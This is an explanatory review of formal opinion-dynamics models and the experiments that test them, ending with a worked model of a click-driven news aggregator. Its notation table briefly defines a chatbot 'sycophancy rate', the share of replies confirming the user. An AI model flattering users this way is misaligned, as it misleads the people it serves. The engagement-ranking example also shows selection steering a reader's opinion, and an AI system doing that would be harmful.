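# Formal models of belief change under AI-selected and AI-generated content

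## Beliefs, exposure and the rules that update them

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they hear from one another and take in new information. The social psychologist John French published one of its first models in 1956, and statisticians, sociologists, physicists and computer scientists have since built many more. In most of these models, people hear from each other directly. Today ranking algorithms pick much of what people read and chatbots write some of it, and both can adapt the next message to the reader's reaction to the last. Researchers modeling this have mostly kept the older mathematics for how people change their opinions and added a machine that supplies the messages.

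### Belief, opinion, attitude and preference

Suppose a city has just opened a bus lane, and a resident thinks it 70% likely that the lane has shortened the average commute. This is a belief, a probability (here 0.7) that a person gives to a factual claim, which traffic counts could support or refute. She also thinks the lane was a good idea. This is an opinion, represented by a number from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for), and traffic counts can't settle it. Her preference is what she wants or would choose, such as driving to work rather than taking the bus. Psychologists usually speak of an attitude, a lasting favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, where modellers speak of an opinion, and the same symbol can stand for either.

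The three can change independently. For example, she may learn that the lane hasn't saved anyone any time but still support it because the street is quieter.

Models often blur the differences between beliefs, opinions and preferences. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to a statement with factual content, but notes that researchers often formalise preferences, attitudes, norms and values in much the same way. They do this for convenience, since the same formula can update any number on a scale, whatever the number represents. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) uses "beliefs" in its title and "opinions" in its abstract, and one of its first examples is the worthiness of a choice, which economists would call a utility. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded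 Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) begins with experts estimating the size of the world's population, which is a question of fact.

Treating beliefs, opinions and preferences alike does little harm when studying only whether people end up agreeing, but it does more when judging whether a change was for the better. A change in belief can be judged by whether it brings the person closer to the truth. Opinions have no such standard, and a change in preference alters the standard by which the person would judge that change.

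Continuous opinions usually run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to +1. Converting from the first scale to the second doubles every distance, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 0.4. The second scale also has a neutral point at zero, which matters for any rule that treats "for" and "against" differently.

### Recommenders, chatbots and the loop

A recommender takes posts, videos or articles that other people have made, and selects and orders the few that a given person will see. A chatbot generates new text in reply to what the person types, so its output need not match anything already in circulation. A model treats both as the source of a message m(t) at step t, and the procedure that determines this message is the selection rule. Commercial recommenders commonly rank items by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and other reactions that a platform counts and tries to increase.

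The person has an update rule, a formula that turns the present opinion and the new message into the next opinion:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), m(t) )

The selection rule turns the record of the person's past reactions into the next message:

m(t) = g( r(0), r(1), …, r(t−1) )

Feedback connects beliefs and exposure. A person's reaction r(t) depends on both the message and their opinion, so a change in opinion changes their reactions, which then change the messages they receive. A system with this feedback is a closed loop. In an open loop, such as when everyone gets the same front page or messages arrive at random, people's opinions may still change, but those changes don't affect what they see next.

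The distinction matters because an update rule's long-run behaviour in an open loop does not predict its behaviour in a closed one. The open-loop case still has to come first, because if a rule already splits a population into camps without any selection, finding camps after adding a recommender is not enough to show that the recommender caused them. In the four rules that follow, the messages come from other people or from observation of the world.

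### Averaging

Under the oldest rule, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights sum to 1. French wanted to measure social power, the ability of one member to move the group, and gave equal weight to every opinion that a person could see. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed arbitrary weights. The "opinions" in his model were beliefs, since each expert held a probability distribution over the outcomes of an experiment. The procedure was meant to bring the experts to a common distribution.

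Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, work through French's model for three people in a row. At each step, the people at the ends average their own opinion with the middle person's, and the middle person averages all three. Suppose their opinions start at −0.8, +0.4 and +1. After one step they are −0.2, +0.2 and +0.7, and after two they are 0, +0.23 and +0.45. The gap between the two ends halves at every step, and all three opinions approach +0.229. This is slightly above the mean of the starting opinions, 0.2, because the middle person's opinion has more weight. Proskurnikov and Tempo derive the weights in the final opinion as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which differ only because of the people's positions in the row.

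If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, repeated averaging always makes opinions settle. They settle on a consensus exactly when at least one person's opinion reaches everybody else, directly or through a chain of listeners. Groups in which some people give their own opinion no weight need a stricter test. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives this test in matrix form: some power of the matrix of weights must contain a column without zeros. This means that, after enough rounds, at least one person's starting opinion must contribute to everyone's current opinion. If two people each fully adopt the other's opinion in every round, they fail this test and keep swapping opinions forever.

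Stubborn people also prevent consensus. If the two people at the ends of the row never move and the middle person keeps averaging all three opinions, the middle person ends up halfway between them. A gradual loss of openness can also prevent consensus if it happens fast enough. Hegselmann and Krause consider someone who listens to one source whose opinion never changes, but gives it less weight at each step. If the weight falls as 1/t, the listener still converges to the source's opinion, but if it falls as 1/t², the listener stops halfway.

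Under averaging, the highest opinion in a group can never rise and the lowest can never fall, so nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. If a model uses this rule and ends with people at −1 and +1, those opinions must have been among its inputs.

By 1964, such models had begun to look defective because they produced agreement so easily. The psychologist Robert Abelson, whom Hegselmann and Krause quote, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that field studies of communities kept finding. Anchors and tolerances are two assumptions that can produce this split.

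### Anchored averaging

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 that people go on being drawn to where they began. Each person mixes the average of the opinions they hear with their own initial opinion, the anchor:

xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − αᵢ) [ wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t) ]

With αᵢ = 0 this is plain averaging, and with αᵢ = 1 the person never moves. For one reader who receives one message at a time, the rule takes a shorter form:

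x(t+1) = α x(0) + β x(t) + γ m(t), with α + β + γ = 1

In the next opinion, the initial opinion has weight α (the anchor weight), the present opinion has weight β (the memory weight), and the new message has weight γ (the content weight).

Suppose a reader starts at −0.5 and a friend repeats the message +1 at every step. The reader puts weight α = 0.2 on the initial opinion (the anchor), β = 0.5 on the current opinion (memory) and γ = 0.3 on the message. The reader's opinion is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.05 after one step and −0.1 − 0.025 + 0.3 = 0.175 after two. If the friend persists, the opinion approaches but never passes (αx(0) + γm)/(α + γ), which is 0.4 here. Without the anchor, it would approach +1. The memory weight does not appear in the limit and affects only the speed of convergence, because the remaining distance is multiplied by β at each step.

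If the friend's belief can also change, with the same weights and an anchor at +1, the two beliefs settle at about 0.06 and 0.44, much closer than they began but still apart.

This rule normally produces lasting disagreement. Hegselmann and Krause show that, given enough positive weights, opinions stabilize, but they reach consensus only if the anchored people already agreed at the start. They reproduce a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which the third person never moves. Opinions that start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75, leaving a gap of 15 points. With the same weights but no anchors for the other three, everyone would end at 75.

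The anchor is conventionally a person's initial opinion, but the algebra doesn't require this. Proskurnikov and Tempo allow it to come from elsewhere, such as the media a person grew up with. Either way, people's final opinions are weighted averages of the anchors and the initial opinions of people without anchors, so again nobody ends up outside the range of the inputs. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports a 2017 claim by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that the Friedkin–Johnsen model was the only one of its kind to have been tested in a sustained series of experiments on human subjects.

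### Averaging within a tolerance

A different answer to Abelson is that people ignore those who are too far away. In the model of Deffuant and colleagues, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold, the tolerance τ, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the difference, where μ is at most one half:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ [ xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t) ], if |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| < τ

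If two people's opinions differ by more than τ, they don't discuss them, and neither opinion changes. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, which builds on earlier work by Krause, everyone updates their opinion at the same time. Each person adopts the unweighted average of all opinions within τ of their own, including their own.

Suppose five people hold beliefs at −0.9, −0.6, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5, the tolerance is 0.4, and everyone moves at once. The two on the left hear only each other and meet at −0.75. On the right, the person at −0.1 hears +0.2 but not +0.5 and moves to +0.05, the person at +0.2 hears both neighbours and stays, and the person at +0.5 hears only +0.2 and moves to +0.35. The three on the right are now all within 0.4 of one another, so at the second step they all move to +0.2. The process then stops, because the two clusters are 0.95 apart and the people in one cannot hear the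 people in the other.

With a tolerance of 0.55, the same five people reach full agreement on the fifth step, at about −0.17. They stayed divided before because none of them held a belief between −0.6 and −0.1, and that gap was slightly wider than the earlier tolerance.

How people meet matters as much. Suppose the tolerance is again 0.4, but people meet in pairs and both move to the midpoint between their positions. If the people at −0.1 and +0.2 meet first, both move to +0.05, and the person at +0.5 is then 0.45 away from each of them and permanently alone. If the people at +0.2 and +0.5 meet first, the person at −0.1 is left alone instead. Either way there are three clusters, whereas simultaneous averaging gave two. Smaller steps can prevent this, because people in the middle then stay there long enough to draw both sides in. Starnini and colleagues trace this effect to simulation work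 from 2004.

*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reports that when everyone has the same tolerance τ, both versions always converge, and any two final opinions are either identical or more than τ apart. Pairwise meetings preserve the group's average opinion, but simultaneous averaging can change it, as it did for the five people above, who started with a mean of −0.18 and agreed on −0.17.

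The number of clusters depends mainly on the tolerance. From simulations that start with opinions spread evenly, Deffuant and colleagues estimate roughly 1/τ clusters on the scale from −1 to +1, so a tolerance of 0.2 gives about five. On their own scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 1/(2τ). For complete consensus in a very large population, Starnini and colleagues report a threshold of 1 on the −1 to +1 scale (0.5 on the 0–1 scale) when people meet in pairs. When people with very many contacts average their opinions simultaneously, the threshold is about 0.4 (0.2 on the 0–1 scale). The pairwise threshold looks high compared with the 1/τ estimate, partly because Deffuant and colleagues did not count the small groups, a few per cent of the population, left near the ends of the scale.

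The relationship between tolerance and agreement is less smooth than these figures suggest. Hegselmann has found a case, mentioned in a footnote to *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025), where a slight increase in tolerance turns a consensus into five clusters. The guarantee of convergence also depends on equal tolerances. In 2007 Lorenz wrote that simulations with unequal tolerances also seemed to converge, but that nobody had proved they must. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (2026), a preprint from October of that year, reports that they do not always do so. Real people surely differ in tolerance, so a realistic simulation may not have finished when its opinions appear to have settled.

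### Bayes' rule

None of the averaging rules has any place for evidence. They combine positions, and a mistaken position counts for as much as a correct one with the same weight. Bayes' rule, from an essay by the English clergyman Thomas Bayes that appeared in 1763, after his death, is a rule for beliefs in the strict sense. Let b(t) be the probability that a person gives to a claim, and let m be a new message. Then

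b(t+1) = b(t) P(m | true) / [ b(t) P(m | true) + (1 − b(t)) P(m | false) ]

where P(m | true) is the chance of receiving that message if the claim is true, and P(m | false) the chance if it is false. The rule is simpler in odds, the probability for divided by the probability against: the new odds are the old odds times P(m | true)/P(m | false).

Suppose our resident gives the claim about the bus lane a 0.2 chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Independent surveys are correct on such questions 70% of the time, and one reports that commutes have shortened. This multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3 and raises her belief to 0.37. A second favourable survey raises it to 0.58.

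In the long run, such a reader's belief converges on the truth. Each favourable survey adds ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 to the logarithm of her odds, and each unfavourable one subtracts the same amount. If the claim is true, 70% of surveys are favourable, so her log-odds rise by 0.34 per survey on average and her belief tends to 1. If it is false, her belief tends to 0 at the same rate. A neighbour who starts at 0.8 and reads the same surveys converges on the same belief, because the fixed difference between their log-odds becomes negligible relative to the accumulated evidence.

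This depends on four conditions that are hard to meet. She must begin with some doubt, because a belief of exactly 0 or 1 never changes. She must be right that the surveys are correct more often than not, though she need not know exactly how reliable they are. If she trusts a source that is usually wrong, she will converge on the falsehood. The surveys must also be separate pieces of evidence. If the second was a newspaper's copy of the first, her belief will be 0.58 when the evidence justifies only 0.37. Finally, nobody can have filtered the surveys without her knowledge, because someone who passes on only the favourable ones can bring her close to certainty about a false claim.

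Averaging can also lead a large group to the truth. If people start with independent errors that have no common bias, the errors cancel out in the consensus, provided that no single person keeps a sizeable share of the influence as the group grows.

The two kinds of rule differ most when a message favours the side the reader already leans toward. Under averaging, someone at +0.8 who reads something at +0.3 becomes more moderate, and someone who reads their own opinion back does not move. Under Bayes' rule, a favourable report raises the belief whatever its current level. Starnini and colleagues call this second pattern directional updating and note that it can reinforce itself, because people who treat their own opinion as a message may move further in the direction they already lean. They also describe distancing, in which a message too far from the reader's view pushes the reader away.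 A model of like-minded content can therefore predict either no change or a steady drift to the extreme, and the choice of update rule alone may explain the difference.

### Notation

The literature has no standard notation. Hegselmann and Krause write ε for the tolerance, but in work on recommenders ε is usually the exploration rate. In one model that Starnini and colleagues review, it is the rate at which people change their minds spontaneously. The anchored rule above uses γ for the content weight, and some other papers use it for a platform's similarity bias. Proskurnikov and Tempo use γ in a related model for the strength of a person's attachment to the anchor, which is nearly the reverse of a content weight. Friedkin and Johnsen's λ is susceptibility to others, or 1 − α. From here on, each symbol has one meaning, regardless of the original paper's notation.

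| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | opinion, from −1 to +1 unless stated otherwise |
| α, β, γ | anchor weight, memory weight and content weight, which sum to 1 |
| τ | tolerance: the largest difference of opinion at which two people still influence each other |
| s | similarity bias: how strongly a platform favours contact between people who already agree |
| ε | exploration rate: the probability that a recommender shows the option that has earned fewer clicks so far |
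| σ | sycophancy rate: the share of a chatbot's replies that confirm what the user has just said |
| θ | cognitive state: everything in a person that affects how they evaluate a system's actions, including beliefs and preferences |

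## Experiments on how one exposure moves an opinion

To test an update rule on a person, an experimenter needs the person's opinion before and after a message, and the message's position. The shift in opinion divided by the initial distance between opinion and message is the content weight for that exposure. This weight is the same at every distance under plain averaging, zero beyond the tolerance, and negative wherever distancing occurs. Plotting shift against distance gives an influence curve, whose shape helps distinguish the rules.

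### The shape of the influence curve

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two such tests, run at the University of Groningen. In the first, 89 sociology students rated 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one other person's rating of one issue, with no name, group or argument attached, and rated the issue again. Each student did this seven to nine times, always with a new issue and a new source, for a total of 617 exchanges.

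The students moved further toward the source when its opinion was further from their own. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 10 points toward a source 50 points away and about 21 points toward one 100 points away, a content weight near 0.2 in both cases. At distance zero, the curve implies a shift of 4 points away from the source. Takács and colleagues interpret this as a slight tendency for people to differ from those who agree with them. But someone who already holds the source's exact opinion can't move toward it, so a little carelessness in the second rating would produce the same figure.

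The second experiment tested whether dislike would reverse the influence. It paired 100 students in real time for 850 interactions. In about half the rounds, a student might learn that the partner had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner), had sent a stigmatizing message or was studying a different subject. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% of students in these rounds moved away from it, against 7.4% in the other rounds, a difference that chance could easily explain. About a third moved toward the partner in either case, and 58% didn't move. However, the treatment lowered average liking only slightly, to 57 out of 100 from 60 in the other rounds, so the result may not extend to people who strongly dislike each other.

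In *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion*, Mäs describes an online experiment conducted with Clemm von Hohenberg and Pradelski. It also found a linear effect, with participants shifting toward the average of other people's opinions in proportion to their distance from it. The researchers used this rule to predict how opinions would change in a whole group, then tested the prediction in a second experiment, where polarization fell when participants could influence each other.

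Older persuasion research found a different pattern. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that early studies suggested a linear relationship between how far a message is from a person's opinion and how much that opinion shifts, but later experiments found this only for small differences. Beyond some distance, the shift shrank again. This would fit a model in which tolerance for differing opinions declines gradually better than one in which people simply average opinions.

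*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) puts these possibilities into one formula. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and d for the distance between opinion and message, the shift is

x(t+1) − x(t) = p (1 − k d) [ m(t) − x(t) ]

where p is the persuasiveness of the message and k is how quickly influence fades with distance. With k = 0 this is plain averaging with content weight p. With k between 0 and 1, influence fades but never reverses. With k above 1, it reverses at distances greater than 1/k. If k is 1.25, for example, people move most when the message is 0.4 away, stay put when it is 0.8 away and recoil from anything further.

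To estimate these numbers, the researchers recruited politically interested Facebook users in the Netherlands, because repulsion should be easiest to find where disagreements are large. In the first study, 199 people gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals before and after reading short posts. In the second, 272 people read statements that the first group had written, together with each writer's party. People moved toward the views they read, and moved less when the writer seemed ideologically distant. There was weak evidence that people moved away from the views they read, but only when the disagreement was very large.

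### Backfire and biased assimilation

In all these studies the message was a position or an argument for one. Much of the case that opinions can move away from a message comes from studies that presented evidence instead. In the best known, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed research on whether it deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents reported becoming more hostile to it.

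Two mechanisms could drive such groups apart. In a backfire, a person who reads unwelcome evidence moves further from the view it supports. In biased assimilation, the person moves toward the view each piece of evidence supports, but gives more weight to agreeable evidence. For example, suppose two people who update by Bayes' rule give a claim probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and both read one favourable and one unfavourable survey, each correct 70% of the time. If they are unbiased, the surveys cancel out and neither person's opinion changes. If each instead gives the unwelcome survey half its proper weight (by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio), they end at 0.70 and 0.30. The gap between them doubles, even though neither moved away from the view that either survey supported. An experiment that finds no backfire therefore doesn't rule out biased assimilation, and an experiment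 that shows everyone the same mixed evidence can't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, supplied the missing comparisons. They adapted the 1979 materials and randomly gave each person two reports, which could be favourable to the death penalty, unfavourable or inconclusive. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later list of corrections, puts the number of participants at 686. On a seven-point scale of belief that the death penalty reduces crime, one report had these average effects:

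| | Report that it reduces crime | Report that it increases crime |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Opponents of the death penalty | +0.31 | −0.20 |

Every effect was in the direction of the evidence. The unwelcome report had the larger effect in both groups, which is the opposite of biased assimilation, though the comparison is rough because the standard errors are about 0.1. Averaging predicts this pattern because the unwelcome report is further from the reader's initial opinion. Unbiased use of Bayes' rule predicts it too. For example, a reader who starts at 0.8 and reads one of the surveys above rises to 0.90 if it is favourable and falls to 0.63 if it is not.

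Replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It raised support for the death penalty less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and, in the corrected figures, by 0.23 among opponents. Many opponents presumably object to executions whether or not they deter anyone.

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In one, a representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs about gun control, starting about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. The graphs hardly affected a combined measure of preferred policies, but those suggesting that gun control fails cut support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. In the other, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with one video from each side,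 two videos for an increase raised the hourly wage that people thought right by $1.40 among supporters and $0.60 among opponents. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $1.70 and $0.70 respectively.

Of 24 estimates across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the information. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these averages could still hide a minority who moved the other way. Such a minority should make opinions more spread out, but the death penalty experiment showed no reliable sign of this. Opinions did spread out in one group that saw videos from both sides of the minimum wage debate, though this would also happen if some people moved further than others.

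Experiments on correcting false claims have had similar results. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter tried 36 versions of an experiment in which corrections had once appeared to backfire, and found that corrections backfired in only one. Coppock (2016) based a dissertation on 20 survey experiments and summarized the resulting view of persuasion in its title, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*.

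The evidence suggests that people's opinions move toward a message, at least when an experimenter chooses it and they read it once. It gives little support to biased assimilation in how people weigh a report they are given. People who choose their own reading may still see mostly evidence that supports their views, but these experiments deliberately remove that choice.

### A month on Twitter and a year on VKontakte

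Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known result on the other side in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposing side, though participants didn't know this in advance.

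Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, which equals 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues estimate a much larger shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every weekly question about the tweets correctly. But such estimates are calculated by attributing the whole group's effect to those who complied. Of the 316 Republicans assigned to the account, 121 answered some but not all of the questions correctly, and dividing 0.12 by their share of the group gives 0.31, the published estimate for them. The estimates would rise like this even if close reading made no difference, so the increase is not separate evidence that more exposure produces more backfire.

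The shift among Republicans is harder to dismiss, because assignment was random. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, and they mention that seeing more politics of any kind, or resentment of elites, might have had the same effect. A stream of partisan tweets also differs from a single report in many ways besides length. The study shows that people can move away from the views they see under realistic conditions, but it doesn't show that they move because those views are far from their own.

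Panels from social networks cover far more people, but researchers have to guess what those people were exposed to. In *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, Kozitsin (2020) followed 1.66 million users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, through snapshots in February, July and December 2018. An algorithm used the bloggers and public pages each user followed to estimate that user's opinion of President Putin on a scale from 0 (strong opponent) to 1 (staunch supporter). Kozitsin counted opinion changes larger than 0.05 and compared their direction with the average opinion of the user's friends.

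Users made 147,344 such shifts between the first and second snapshots, 60% of them toward their friends' average. They made 84,210 between the second and third, 58% of them toward it. Shifts toward and away from the average both generally became more likely as users' distance from it grew. The likelihood of shifting toward it exceeded that of shifting away by the most at middling distances. Users with a clear political side were least likely to become more extreme when their friends' average was near the centre.

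If friends caused all these shifts, about 40% of them would be repulsion, far more than any of the experiments found. Kozitsin suggests errors in the estimates as another explanation. A user whose friends are mostly strong supporters is probably a strong supporter too, even if the algorithm rates him as a moderate. If strong supporters are becoming less supportive of the president for their own reasons, his estimated opinion will move away from theirs even though no one repelled him. Shifts toward friends are equally ambiguous, since friends often follow the same sources and may react to the same news at different times. A presidential election also took place between the first two snapshots. An update rule should be able to reproduce these population data, but the data can't establish which rule individual users follow.

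### What the first step leaves open

Even a perfect measurement of one exposure would not determine what happens after many. Suppose a reader at 0 sees a message at +1 and moves to 0.1. Plain averaging with a content weight of 0.1 fits this exactly. So does anchored averaging with α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. A third possibility is averaging in which the content weight halves each time the message returns. If the reader keeps seeing the same message, the three rules give:

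| Messages seen | Plain averaging | Anchored averaging | Halving content weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.336 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.446 | 0.187 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.187 |

The first step can't distinguish the first two rules because the reader's current opinion is still the anchor. The anchored rule gives x(1) = (α + β) x(0) + γ m(0), so one exposure identifies γ but only the sum of α and β. The long-run opinion depends on how that sum is split between them. For this reader, it is γ/(α + γ), which falls from 1 to 0.1 as α rises from 0 to 0.9. A single shift of 0.1 is therefore compatible with any long-run outcome from no further movement to complete conversion.

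Averages across people are also ambiguous. A mean shift of 0.1 may mean that everyone moved by 0.1, or that one person in ten moved all the way. In the second case, the effect of further exposures depends on whether the other nine can be moved. This case is a real possibility, since 58% of the Groningen students did not move after the first exposure.

A second exposure could in principle distinguish plain from anchored averaging, but their predictions would then differ by only 0.01 on the scale from −1 to +1. The unexplained variation in the first Groningen experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on that scale. With that much noise, a study would need about 5,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the first step is known exactly. After ten exposures the difference is 0.2, and a dozen people would be enough if the noise stayed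 the same, so repeating the message helps more than recruiting more people.

Another test is to stop the messages and see whether the reader's opinion drifts back. Under plain averaging, it stays at 0.65 after the tenth message. Under the anchored rule, it drifts from 0.45 back to about 0.14 in ten further steps, if α and β keep their proportions when no message arrives. But forgetting, or news from the other side, could produce the same drift. The first Dutch Facebook study included a follow-up after about a week, but a shift that lasts a week is evidence against an anchor only if the anchor is supposed to act within days.

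The cleanest test would compare people who reached the same opinion from different starting points. Suppose one person has risen from 0 to 0.3 and another has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, and both now see a message at +1. Plain averaging moves both to 0.37. The anchored rule moves the first to 0.34 and the second to 0.40, because it also pulls each person back toward their starting opinion. With the noise assumed above, about 280 people in each group would be enough.

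In the Groningen experiments, when students saw their partner's position and then received a persuasive message, their second opinion shift was far smaller than their first. The first shift had closed only part of the distance to the partner's position, so with a constant content weight the second should have been only modestly smaller. Takács and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on constant weights in models with repeated interactions. Either a weight that fades with repetition or a strong anchor would explain the result.

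### Models without measurements

Modellers have complained for years about the shortage of data for testing their models. Moussaid, Kämmer and colleagues wrote in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (2013) that models borrowed from physics lacked systematic empirical validation. Chacoma and Zanette warned in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* that without an empirical basis such models remain "mere metaphors". *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) repeats the criticism, citing a 2017 review by Flache and others on the lack of research connecting the models' assumptions to evidence.

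A flexible model can fit past observations and still predict badly, so fitting it to data is not enough. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) used an online experiment with 861 people to fit an averaging model in which each person has their own susceptibility to influence. It then tested the model on data not used in the fitting. The paper, published sixty years after French's model, claimed to be the first to test the predictive power of a quantitative opinion model in this way.

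Calibration can change the practical conclusions drawn from a model. In simulations for *Polarization on Social Media*, showing people more opposing views led to consensus if repulsion began only at large disagreements, but to two hostile camps if it began at small ones. With the values estimated from the Dutch participants, less personalization reduced polarization. Kozitsin (2021) proposed a deliberately minimal model that researchers can calibrate on real data, and found that a version fitted to an online social network could reproduce both fragmented and polarizing populations.

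The Dutch simulation assumes that people respond to repeated messages the same way each time, which its experiments did not test. The researchers took their estimates from each participant's response to a message, and the simulation applies that response over and over. The formula has no anchor and no weight that fades with repetition. If either exists in real people, the simulated opinions will move further than real ones, even though the model matches the measured shifts.

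## A reader and a news aggregator that learns from clicks

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a news aggregator that uses a reader's past clicks to choose each article, whereas the experimenter chose the message in the experiments above. The model has one reader, one issue and one news source, and is simple enough to solve by hand.

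### The reader and the recommender

The reader follows the anchored rule. Every article argues fully for one side, so its position m(t) is either +1 or −1:

x(t+1) = α x(0) + β x(t) + γ m(t)

She also decides whether to click on the article, with probability

P(click) = ½ + ½ x(t) m(t)

In the model, confirmation bias is a reader's tendency to click more often on articles that support her side. A neutral reader clicks on half of all articles, while a reader at +0.6 clicks on 80% of the articles that support her side and 20% of those that oppose it.

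The aggregator cannot observe her opinion. It first shows her one article of each kind, in random order. After that, it compares the share of +1 articles she has clicked on with the share of −1 articles she has clicked on. It shows an article from the position with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and one from the other position with probability ε, the exploration rate. If the shares are equal, it picks a position at random.

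Clicks affect what the aggregator shows next, but they don't directly change the reader's opinion, which responds to every headline whether or not she opens the article. Rossi and colleagues defend this assumption partly with research suggesting that people often change their opinions on very little information, but their main reason is to isolate the effect of selection. If articles arrive at random, half support each side and she gives both the same weight, so her confirmation bias can't tilt her opinion. Any tilt must come from the aggregator's choice of articles.

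### Two long-run opinions

Suppose +1 articles keep the higher click share. The average position of the articles shown is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. The reader's average opinion stops changing when x = αx(0) + βx + γ(1 − 2ε). Since 1 − β = α + γ, this gives

x₊ = [αx(0) + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

If −1 articles keep the higher share instead, the average position changes sign:

x₋ = [αx(0) − γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

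A reader starts mildly in favour, at 0.30, with α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15, and her aggregator has ε = 0.05. Her long-run opinion is (0.045 + 0.135)/0.30 = +0.60 if +1 leads and (0.045 − 0.135)/0.30 = −0.30 if −1 leads.

With random articles (ε = ½), the last term disappears and her opinion averages 0.15. Balanced news therefore moves her too, because it averages to zero and pulls her toward neutral. The aggregator can shift her average by 0.45 from 0.15 in either direction.

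These figures are averages over time. During a long run of +1 articles, her opinion rises to 0.65. A single −1 article then lowers it to 0.35, and it regains most of that drop over the next few articles.

The long-run click rate is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)x₊ = 0.77 if +1 leads and ½ − ½(1 − 2ε)x₋ = 0.635 if −1 leads. Articles chosen at random have a click rate of 0.50.

When +1 leads, any reader with an anchor between 0 and 0.9 becomes more extreme. A reader with an anchor above 0.9 becomes less extreme, because one article in twenty still takes the opposite position. In most of the simulations that Rossi and colleagues ran, the reader's average opinion was more extreme than her anchor.

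### How a few clicks can decide the side

The reader in the example begins with a preference for +1 articles, but she can end up at −0.30 after a bad start. Under the model's rules, +1 leads after the first two articles with probability 0.41, −1 leads with probability 0.13, and otherwise they are tied.

Suppose she happened to open the −1 article and skip the other. The aggregator now shows −1 articles 95% of the time, and two of them are enough to take her opinion below zero. From then on she really is more likely to click on −1 articles, so by the time the aggregator shows her a +1 article, she will probably skip it.

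Such a lead can still reverse. In one simulation, −1 articles dominated at first and +1 articles took over later. But reversals become less likely as the record of past clicks grows.

The readers who can end up on either side are those whose anchor lies between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and +(γ/α)(1 − 2ε). A lead for −1 lasts only if it produces a reader who prefers −1 articles, which requires x₋ < 0, and a lead for +1 likewise requires x₊ > 0. With the weights above, the range runs from −0.9 to +0.9. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, it shrinks to between −0.45 and +0.45. Rossi and colleagues derived these limits from average behaviour and did not prove them for every run, but their simulations matched them closely.

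The limits don't give the probability of each outcome. In the simulations, readers with an anchor of zero ended up on each side about equally often. With an anchor of 0.33, the share who ended up on the positive side ranged from half to all, depending on the weights.

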